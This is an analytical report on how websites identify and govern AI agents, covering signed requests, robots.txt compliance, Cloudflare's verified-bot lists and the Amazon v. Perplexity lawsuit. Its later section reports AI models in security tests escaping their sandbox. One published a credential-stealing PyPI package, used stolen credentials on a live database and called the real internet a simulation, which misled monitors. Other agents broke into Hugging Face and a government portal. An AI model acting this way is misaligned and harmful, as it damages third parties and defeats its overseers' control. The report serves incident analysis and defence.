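Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent. The sender could be a person, a harmful bot, or a harmless agent whose operator has not adopted the protocol. In email, unauthenticated messages became more suspicious as most honest senders adopted authentication. Unsigned web requests are less likely to become more suspicious in this way because people's browsers do not sign their requests.

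Suppose an airline's website receives 1,000 visits: 600 from people, 380 from harmless agents and 20 from harmful agents. If no agent signs its requests, 2% of unsigned visits are harmful. If every harmless agent signs and no harmful one does, 620 visits are unsigned, and 20 of them (3.2%) are harmful. Even then, an airline that refused all unsigned visitors would turn away 30 people for each harmful agent.

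Signatures would be more informative if combined with a detector that recognises automation. In the same example, a perfect detector would pick out the 400 agents, and the 20 without signatures would be exactly the harmful ones. Real detectors make mistakes and harmful agents can sign too, so the result would be less exact, but the combination would at least spare the 600 people.

Honest operators' main reason to sign requests is to get past defences that treat all automation as abuse. Google's IETF presentation *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025) described agents as "guilty by association" and argued that they would need special treatment to succeed. Some companies now offer this. According to CHEQ, which sells bot protection, Shopify announced in May 2026 that agents with authenticated signatures would qualify for higher rate limits.

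Signing also makes an agent easier to refuse, and it does not guarantee entry. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent identified itself with signature headers, but Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to CAPTCHAs, left it stuck on a verification page. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which run on the user's own machine, got through. The researchers suspected that something in ChatGPT Agent's headers caused the delay but did not say what, so the result does not prove that signing hurt it. Still, operators will have little reason to sign if agents that blend in with human visitors get better access.

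### Who signs and who checks

Signing was rare at the start of 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents based largely on public information, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that sites could check. Six used User-Agent strings like Chrome's and connected from residential or local IP addresses.

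Several large companies have since begun to sign requests. Google signs some of those from Google-Agent, its name for AI agents hosted on its servers. It calls the signing experimental and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and User-Agent strings too, partly because sites have spent decades building systems and policies around them. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Amazon Bedrock AgentCore as signing by default.

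Meta started signing requests without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports findings by Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot protection. Segura noticed that from about 12 October 2026, Meta was signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, and its crawler, Meta-WebIndexer. Muse browses and shops for its users from cloud servers and had not previously identified itself to sites. At the end of October, Meta's public crawler documentation still described only a check based on IP addresses, so a site owner who relied on it would not have known to look for signatures.

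Several companies can check signatures, although few agents sign their requests. Lumar reports that Cloudflare, Akamai and Vercel, which deliver web pages for other companies, verify them. DataDome has added support for Meta's signatures, and Visa has built a scheme for agent payments on the same protocol. Sites that use these services may not need to write their own software.

These sources don't show how much agent traffic is signed. Segura said that DataDome still saw a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta but gave no figure. DataDome still uses browser details to recognise Meta's unsigned requests. Google says only that it signs a subset of its requests. Lumar rates adoption as "early production" and still niche on the open web.

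The agents from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta that sign their requests all run on company servers, where the operator can keep the private key secret. Signing is harder for an agent in the user's browser. If the operator put the same key in every copy of its software, any user could extract it and sign requests in the operator's name. If each user had a separate key, sites could use it to track that user across the web. Meunier and Major warn against keys that represent individuals. The operator could keep the key on its own server and have each copy ask for signatures, but the server would then see which sites every user visits.

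## Approved-bot lists and robots.txt

An airline that recognises travelbot.example by its signature still has to decide whether to let it in. Few site owners have time to research every bot, so many rely on someone else's list. Cloudflare's Verified Bots is one of the most influential. To stay on it, a bot must follow the instructions that sites publish for bots in robots.txt, which bots have otherwise been free to ignore.

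### Two requests that nothing enforces

A site puts these instructions in a text file called robots.txt. The convention dates from 1994, and the IETF turned it into a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. A shop's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay away from the whole site. In the last two, the owner asks every other bot to keep out of the checkout pages. A bot that follows the standard downloads the file first, finds the lines that apply to it and skips the pages they list. But the file doesn't block anything, so a bot that requests a forbidden page will normally get it. Cloudflare compares robots.txt to a sign with the rules at a community pool.

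A site can also ask a bot to slow down by sending the status code 429 ("Too Many Requests") instead of the page. It can add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. The bot can ignore this too.

Search engines had a good reason to cooperate, because sites that welcomed them got visitors in return. AI companies send far fewer visitors. A month before publishing *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare counted about 14 Google crawls for every visitor Google sent to a site. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Cloudflare's figures for AI crawlers in July 2026 ranged from 118 to nearly 50,000 crawls per visitor.

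Even so, most popular sites do not disallow AI bots in robots.txt. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites and could read the file on 6,368 of them. Of these, 16.8% disallowed GPTBot and 6.7% disallowed OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search. Another 715 sites denied access to the file. That may backfire, because a bot that follows RFC 9309 treats such a site as having no restrictions.

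### How many bots obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test at Duke University. They recorded traffic to 36 university websites for 40 days in early 2025 and identified 130 bots by the names the bots gave. On one busy site, they changed robots.txt every two weeks, first asking bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to visit only one section of the site, and finally to stay off the site entirely. They exempted Googlebot and seven other bots from the last two restrictions.

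The table gives the share of behaviour that complied, with busier bots counting for more.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Browsers run by scripts | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. The first column overstates the effect of the rule, because many bots were already leaving 30 seconds between pages before the site asked them to. An operator's promise to obey also did not reliably predict compliance. BrightEdge's crawler, whose operator says it respects robots.txt, scored zero when the site closed everything. PerplexityBot, whose operator made no such promise, scored 90% on the second rule and 20% on the third.

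The low scores have several possible causes. Of the 47 bots in the strictest test, 15 never downloaded robots.txt, so they could not have responded to the change. Some visitors may also have used another bot's name. All the results come from a single university site.

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested AI services that open pages to answer a user's question. Between September and November 2026, they put pages containing secret codes on two of their own websites, asked each service about a page, and compared the answers with their server logs. Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, had downloaded robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested it. The researchers found no robots.txt requests from xAI either, but they could have missed some because xAI's fetcher sends the User-Agent string of an ordinary browser.

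The experiment showed which services check the rules, but it could not show which ones break them because both websites allowed every bot. Other counts suggest that some do. PPC Land cites a finding by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access, that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached pages that sites had disallowed. *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that ChatGPT-User bypassed robots.txt on 54% of the pages checked, more than any other bot in the comparison.

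Chen and colleagues also sent the services a 429 ("too many requests") error with a request to wait ten seconds. None waited and then tried again. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up, which makes even less work for the site than waiting and retrying would. xAI kept sending several overlapping requests for each question, as it did even when nothing was wrong.

### Whether a user's agent is a crawler

OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot used to obey robots.txt. It stayed out when the Duke researchers closed their site, and it complied in Cloudflare's August 2025 test. In December 2025, according to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the commitment to obey robots.txt from its description of the bot. OpenAI reasons that a person starts each visit, so "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic, by contrast, promises to obey robots.txt even when a user has asked for the page.

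RFC 9309 doesn't settle this. Chen and colleagues note that it sets rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and does not mention visits that a user triggers. OpenAI's side has a reasonable argument. Nobody expects a person to read robots.txt before opening a page in Chrome, and an assistant that opens the same page for that person puts about the same load on the site. Many robots.txt instructions also make little sense for agents. The shop in the example probably closed its checkout pages because they are useless in search results, but a shopping agent that obeyed the file could not complete a purchase.

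The argument is weaker for services that keep what they fetch. In every completed trial of their APIs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI reused its copy for about half an hour, and the other two for a day or more. A service that stores pages and serves them to other customers is doing part of a search engine's job. The site may also lose advertising revenue, because a user whose software reads the page may never see the ads.

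Crawling triggered by users is now too common to overlook. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which it grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. A better version of robots.txt would let sites give separate instructions for indexing a page, reading it to a user and buying something on it. Cloudflare sorts bots by what they do, which is a step towards this.

### What it takes to be verified

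Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. A bot can identify itself by signing its requests with Web Bot Auth, by publishing its IP addresses and keeping a stable User-Agent string, or by using reverse DNS, a lookup that shows which domain an address belongs to. To avoid abusing its access, it has to obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable rate and not try to get around site owners' wishes. Cloudflare applies these rules to agents that act for users as well as to crawlers, so it has in effect sided with Anthropic. If it enforces them strictly, ChatGPT-User should have trouble staying on the list.

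Operators apply through an online form. Cloudflare publishes the approved bots in BotBase, a directory that records what each one does, such as "Search", "Training", "Agent" (visiting a page for a person) or "Transact" (checking out). It also labels a bot "direct" if one operator controls everything it does, and "intermediary" if many users can give it tasks. A site might trust an intermediary's operator without trusting all of its users.

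Until July 2026, sites behind Cloudflare let in all verified bots by default. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, explains that a verified bot now gets in only if the site allows its category, while Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. An unverified agent therefore starts at a serious disadvantage on many sites.

### How Perplexity lost its place

In 2025 some of Cloudflare's customers complained about Perplexity, a company whose AI uses web pages to answer questions. They had disallowed its bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules, but Perplexity could still describe their pages.

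Cloudflare tested this by buying several new domains that no search engine had listed. It closed them to all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it still gave detailed answers about their content. According to Cloudflare, after a site blocked the declared bots, a crawler posing as Chrome on a Mac visited it, using addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switching between networks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million requests a day from this crawler, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare announced that it had removed Perplexity from its approved-bot list and begun blocking the disguised crawler.

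Perplexity denied that it trains AI models on what it collects. It argued that its assistant is an agent and not a crawler because it opens pages only when a user asks a question. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from the browser service Browserbase for Perplexity's.

The first argument is relevant to robots.txt but doesn't excuse evading a block, and the site owners had specifically blocked Perplexity-User, the bot that Perplexity sends on behalf of users. If the second argument is right, Cloudflare's count of disguised requests is too high, but that wouldn't explain how Perplexity learned what was on the test domains. Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the story because it sells the tools that blocked the crawler, but the test is simple enough for anyone with a new domain to repeat. The question of when an agent must identify itself has since reached the courts in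 Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

### Watching bots after approval

Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, introduced a system that keeps checking bots after they join the list. Cloudflare compares verification to a driving licence, which shows that someone once passed a test but not how they will drive next year. The company acted only after customers had complained. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the system was already running inside the company.

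Cloudflare already scores individual requests for risk, and the new system is meant to measure trust, as Lee and Elmore define the two terms. A site should immediately stop an agent that suddenly tries 50 passwords, however good its record, but one bad request should not destroy trust that took months to earn.

It measures two behaviours:

- whether a bot keeps to robots.txt
- what it does after a site sends a 429

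For the second, the system records whether the bot slows down, pauses or carries on at the same rate, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds ongoing behavior checks to Verified Bot status* (2026), a machine-written summary. Cloudflare combines the results into a "trust band", a range that shows how consistently the bot respects site owners' wishes, and gives the behaviours behind the assessment. A bot's band can rise or fall. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public statistics site, and later to let customers set the band below which they treat a bot differently.

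As of October, Cloudflare had not announced a launch date or a numerical scale, or said what would happen to a bot that fell below a customer's threshold.

How Cloudflare counts compliance will matter a great deal, because a bot that never reads robots.txt breaks no rule on a site that allows it. Suppose 6.7% of sites bar a bot, as AnswerIndex found for OAI-SearchBot, and the bot visits all sites equally often without reading the file. About 93% of its visits would comply by chance. To distinguish that bot from one that follows robots.txt, Cloudflare would have to count only the sites that bar it. The 429 measure has a similar gap, since a small bot that never receives a request to slow down will have no record.

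Robots.txt can also misstate what a site wants. A site's file may bar a bot that its firewall lets through, for example because the owner changed one and forgot the other. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced Bot Preference Sync, which rewrites the file to match the settings in the customer's Cloudflare account. Cloudflare's *Say it once* explains that the names of the bots to bar come from BotBase. The sync should make robots.txt better evidence of what a site wants. On many sites, Cloudflare will also be writing the instructions, checking whether bots follow them and publishing the result.

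### What a crawling record can judge

Cloudflare can observe both measures directly. It knows what the robots.txt file contained, which page the bot requested and when, so it doesn't have to guess at anyone's motives. A trust band would be quite informative for a news site worried about copying and server bills.

A record of robots.txt compliance and 429 ("too many requests") responses would be much less useful to a shop. Suppose a thief tells an agent to buy a laptop with a stolen card. The agent slowly opens five permitted pages, fills in the form and pays. It has obeyed robots.txt and never received a 429, so its record is better than that of an honest research assistant that opens one forbidden article for a student.

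Operators who are careful about crawling may well be careful about fraud too, in which case a high band would be weak evidence of honesty. Crawling data alone can't show whether they are. A shop would also need records of disputed payments, cancelled orders and false claims, most of which are held by shops and banks. Cloudflare removes bots it catches attacking sites, but that is separate from the two behaviours the band is based on. An intermediary's band would also average over all its users, so a few thieves would barely affect it.

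### Who decides which agents get in

Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across all the sites behind Cloudflare "a deterrent with teeth". Critics of gatekeepers worry about the same power, because if a few companies decide which bots are trusted, they also decide which new agents get a chance.

The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* for the Web Bot Auth working group called for attention to barriers facing new bots, and for a design without new "choke points" around their identity. Web Bot Auth largely avoids such choke points, since anyone with a domain can sign their bot's requests. But the draft charter also put sharing reputations out of scope, which leaves judging bots to whoever has enough traffic to observe them. This favours companies of Cloudflare's size, which may become a choke point for approving bots.

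Small operators are the most likely to be left off approved-bot lists. Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, an older version of its rules, required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains so that it would show up in Cloudflare's samples. An assistant with 50 users who each open ten pages a day makes only 500 requests, so it would not have qualified, and being off the list would have made it harder to grow. The current documentation does not mention a minimum, but a small bot still gives Cloudflare little behaviour to assess.

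Large companies are in a better position than small ones. In August Cloudflare set new conditions for crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI training. For example, their operators must let sites opt out of AI summaries and show which pages they made available for training. By September Cloudflare had announced an "Accountable" designation under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft (*Have it both ways*, 2026). Those conditions may be good for publishers, but a two-person company is unlikely to get a similar arrangement.

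Cloudflare answers in part that site owners make the final decision and can admit an unverified bot or refuse a verified one. Lee and Becker also say that the company is making verification more open and easier to understand. An earlier Cloudflare position paper, *Control starts with Transparency*, proposed making bot identities public, as Certificate Transparency does for certificates. Lee and Becker concede that the system may not work for users who cannot risk being identifiable, that small sources of traffic need privacy, and that the current measures "won't fit the entire web for all time".

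A shared list has some advantages even for small bot operators. Without one, each site would have to judge bots alone, and many would probably admit the well-known ones and block the rest. Applying once to Cloudflare is also far less work than asking thousands of sites separately. Site owners are free to choose which bots to admit, but that freedom matters less in practice because many never change the default settings.

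Recourse is the weakest part of the arrangement. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) introduced a page where operators can follow their applications, edit them and declare how their bots use content, which helps them correct mistakes in their applications. The published rules list what will get a bot removed, including an unpatched security flaw or, for AI crawlers, ignoring a request for a delay between pages, which isn't part of RFC 9309. They describe no way to appeal. An operator that disagrees with Cloudflare's judgment can apply again or ask individual sites for an exception. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, but there are several browser makers, and they can disagree.

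Trust bands could make a loss of access harder to contest. Removal from the list is a decision with a date and a stated reason. But if thousands of customers set the same threshold, a bot that falls just below it could lose access to all their sites overnight while remaining officially verified.

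## A malicious package published by a known company's model

Approved-bot lists judge a bot largely by who operates it and how it has behaved before. PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language, instead lets nearly anyone publish and relies on people and programs to find harmful uploads. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, published a malicious package on PyPI during a security test. PyPI's automated systems removed the package within about an hour, before Anthropic had noticed.

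### How PyPI finds malware

A package is a bundle of code that a programmer can install with one command. Sharma notes in *Anthropic Incident* (2026) that anyone with a free account can publish one, and the code can run as soon as somebody installs it. Programmers created more than 130,000 new projects in 2025, or about 360 a day (PyPI, 2025). By April 2026, they were creating between 700 and 800 a day (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

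PyPI makes a few checks before a package appears. It requires publishers to use a second login factor as well as a password, flags new projects whose names closely resemble existing ones, and refuses sign-ups from some email domains that spammers have used.

Most detection of malicious packages happens after publication. Security companies download new packages and often run them on isolated machines to see what they do. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) introduced a "Report project as malware" button, which any logged-in user can use to report a package and link to the suspicious code. Selected researchers can send reports directly from their own software.

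An administrator can then quarantine the project, which stops anyone from installing or changing it, and can restore it if the report was wrong. Previously, administrators could only delete a project, which was very hard to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the feature's first months and restored one, after its owner fixed a rule violation. That is a good record, but people had chosen those projects by hand.

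PyPI had only one full-time security employee in 2024, so it planned to automate quarantine for nights and weekends. Under one proposal, reports from two trusted researchers, or from one researcher and one ordinary user, would be enough to quarantine a package. A version of this was working by spring 2026. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day.

### An hour on the registry

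Irregular, which builds security exercises for Anthropic, supplied the test. Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model published a package meant to steal login credentials from the fictional company, and real computers installed it.

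Mythos 5 took far longer to open a PyPI account than to decide to publish. According to Anthropic's later assessment, from September, the run had 1,881 actions. The model chose its plan before the 70th and published the package around the 1,400th, after spending hundreds of actions looking for an email address and a phone number. PyPI's ban on known abusive email domains probably slowed it down, but it eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not banned.

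Anthropic's July report says the package was available for "roughly one hour", and its September assessment says PyPI removed it within an hour. The July report says PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically, but does not name the system. Automatic quarantine, triggered by reports from security companies, would fit that description.

Fifteen real systems ran the package in that time. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new uploads for malware. The known harm came through one company's scanner, which had access to working credentials. The package sent these to Mythos 5, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, also runs suspicious packages, but says it does so on temporary machines that hold no credentials worth stealing.

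Removing the package did not stop Mythos 5, which already had the credentials and was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time.

Anthropic did not discover the upload until July. It had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. By the next day it had identified the PyPI incident and two other break-ins by its models. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had been able to reach by then had not noticed anything. The report gives no date for the upload but says that the earliest of the three incidents was in April, so the delay could have been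 as long as four months.

### Why so few computers ran the package

An earlier attack on PyPI shows that the number was low largely because of luck. In spring 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to add malware to litellm, a package that programmers install 15 to 20 million times a week. PyPI quarantined it after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time people and programs had downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times. At that rate, about 780 downloads a minute, there would have been roughly 47,000 downloads even if PyPI had removed it within one hour. Mythos 5's package was new, and hardly anyone had a reason to install it except to scan it.

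Automated removal also takes time. When attackers infected another package, telnyx, PyPI quarantined it automatically after 3 hours and 42 minutes. Nearly half of that time passed before anyone reported the problem.

PyPI therefore advises programmers to use a "cooldown", a setting that makes their software ignore any package published in, for example, the past three days. This would have protected them from all three packages. Security scanners would still install new uploads immediately, so they could find malware while everyone else waited. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, unless the programmer's tools make an exception for them.

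The Mythos 5 case is weak evidence that PyPI can stop malicious agents in general. Anthropic found no sign that the model tried to hide what it had done, and a package with disguised code might have stayed up longer. The public knows who made this package only because Anthropic kept a record and published it. If other agents have uploaded malware that the scanners missed, PyPI's figures would not include it.

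### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a security test. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the activity lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026 and ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. An AI system that sorts security alerts had helped the team notice the attack.

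Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent but said the company did not know which model the agent used. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then the agents had spent several days attacking OpenAI's internal network. Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who was behind the attack, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down.

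In the third case, which began with a question about medical spending, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June, Australian time. The site held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Documents later released in parliament, and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems, and said the agent had accessed no personal information.

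| | PyPI package | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who detected it first | PyPI's automated systems | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| When the operator knew | 24 July, up to four months after the upload | 20 July, a week after the activity ended | By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach |
| Time from then until the operator told the victim | 3 days | About a day | At least 29 days |

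### Who tells the victim

An abuse contact is an address where a victim can complain about someone's traffic. It works only if the victim has noticed an attack and knows whom to write to. Hugging Face had noticed but didn't know who the operator was, and the Australian government had not noticed. In both cases, the operator had to contact the victim.

OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw it about 36 hours later in a daily check. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A staffed emergency contact could have shortened the delay after the notice was sent, but OpenAI had already waited at least 29 days to send it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said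 it wanted to finish its investigation first and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

AI companies are not the only ones slow to report incidents. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them, the agency took 50 days or more to report the breach after learning of it. The law behind those reports covers personal information and makes whoever holds the data responsible for reporting. It would not obviously have required OpenAI to report an agent that took other people's non-personal files.

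OpenAI has argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents (Fortune, 2026). It said this in September, after outside researchers revealed that its agents had left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for future cases. OpenAI didn't need a standard to write to a victim whose name it already knew, though the lack of one may explain uncertainty about what to publish.

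Incident databases gave no warning because they depend on public reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has entries for both the PyPI and Medicare cases. It dates the PyPI entry, listed under *Claude Mythos 5*, to Anthropic's announcement, but dates the Medicare entry to the breach itself. Using these dates to measure how quickly companies disclose incidents would give misleading results.

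Public disclosure was more useful than the formal channels. OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack prompted the search in which Anthropic found the PyPI incident. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach when it reviewed its own records after the attack. Neither discovery depended on a victim's complaint, but both might have come later, or not at all, if the Hugging Face attack had stayed secret.

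### Judging the package or its publisher

PyPI could judge the package without knowing who made it because the harmful code was in the package. A scanner could run the code and record what it did. Many other sites have nothing comparable to examine, because a fraudulent order can look exactly like an honest one.

A system that judged packages by their publisher could easily have made things worse. Anthropic had no record of publishing malware, so a site would have had good reason to trust a package signed in its name. The throwaway email address that Mythos 5 used was more suspicious than a genuine Anthropic signature would have been. As with certificates, proof of who owns an agent is weak evidence of what it will do.

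Mythos 5 would probably not have signed anything. Anthropic thought the test was offline, so it had no reason to give the model a way to identify itself to websites. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were internal too. Web Bot Auth and approved-bot lists cover agents that an operator means to send onto the web, so they would probably have missed all three.

Identity checks are more useful against impostors, such as the attackers who infected litellm after stealing the means to publish under its name. PyPI lets publishers attach a signed statement about how they produced a release, so users can notice when a release did not come through the usual process. In 2025, 17% of uploads carried such a statement. These statements do not help when a trusted publisher's own agent misbehaves.

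The agent's own account of its actions was also unreliable. During the run, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1% that the model had clearly judged real in the original run. Anthropic's July report had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but in September the company concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. PyPI's defences examined only the package, so that reasoning could not mislead them.

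Judging content without knowing the sender can also go wrong. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained malicious code. The filters could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. A reliable way to show who was asking might have prevented the mistake.

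PyPI could remove the package but not correct the agent that made it, whereas Anthropic could change every later test. Anthropic paused its security tests, built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, and asked outside testers to check that their test systems are sealed. An agent without a responsible operator may have nobody to make such changes or keep the records that show they are needed. Even a search with records can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 test runs, overlooked a fourth break-in from January that was discovered only in August. Its next search covered about 481 million records, and no outsider could have carried it out without Anthropic's help.

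## Agents that use a customer's own login

An agent that shops through a customer's account has that customer's permission, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Since August 2025, Amazon has been trying to keep one such agent, the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet web browser, out of its store. That same month, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using crawlers that evaded blocks. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and the courts have had to consider who is responsible when an agent shops through a customer's login.

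### What Amazon's servers see

Suppose a customer who is signed in to Amazon asks the Assistant to reorder coffee filters. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals court's opinion in the case, describes how the system works:

1. Comet runs on the customer's computer, as Chrome does. It requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
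3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. Comet carries them out, and Amazon receives the resulting request from the customer's computer.
5. The cycle repeats until the Assistant has finished the task.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon sees the customer's home IP address and login cookie. According to Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Perplexity's Comet browser also identified itself as Google Chrome.

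The usual defences don't work well against an agent that uses a customer's own login. A blocklist could only block the customer's own IP address. An approved-bot list applies to bots that identify themselves, which Comet's agent does not do. Behavioural detection might spot the agent, but its false-alarm rate is uncertain, and each false alarm would lock a paying customer out of their own account.

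Amazon was able to recognise Comet for a short time. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the complaint's allegation that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed Comet's User-Agent string to avoid the block. Whatever the motive, the barrier lasted less than a day, even though Amazon has far more engineers than most shops.

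### Whose permission counts

Amazon objects that Perplexity enters without permission and hides the fact. Its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), calls this trespass with "code rather than a lockpick". Kaba's letter says that Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, so that Amazon can monitor them and restrict the ones that cause trouble. It also says that Perplexity's agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, and doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

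Perplexity replied in a blog post titled "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal's summary, the company held that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. In court Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of entering Amazon's computers. It also said Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon launched its own shopping agents in 2025, so its motives are probably mixed.

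*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) generalizes Perplexity's position, arguing that an agent should have the same presumption of access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". This principle also causes trouble for Perplexity, because Amazon's customers have agreed to its Conditions of Use. An agent that inherits a customer's rights should presumably inherit the customer's obligations too, including any duty to disclose the agent. The paper also accepts that agents still need some form of identification.

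Whether an agent may use a site is also a separate question from whether it must disclose that it is an agent. A shop could be required to serve customers' agents and still be entitled to know which visitors are agents. The two questions get mixed up in practice because Amazon would use the disclosure to block the agent, which gives Perplexity a strong reason not to disclose. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that OAuth and similar protocols can make a user's permission narrow and revocable, but they don't settle whether the agent should be allowed in when the site objects.

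### How the courts have ruled

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and violating the law can be a crime.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected there. She relied on a 2016 appeals ruling about Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social-media contacts in one place. Power had its users' consent when it caused messages to go out through Facebook, but it carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. Likewise, Perplexity's Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes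 an emerging rule under which an agent would need both permissions.

The order never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for a week to let Perplexity appeal, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had put it on hold.

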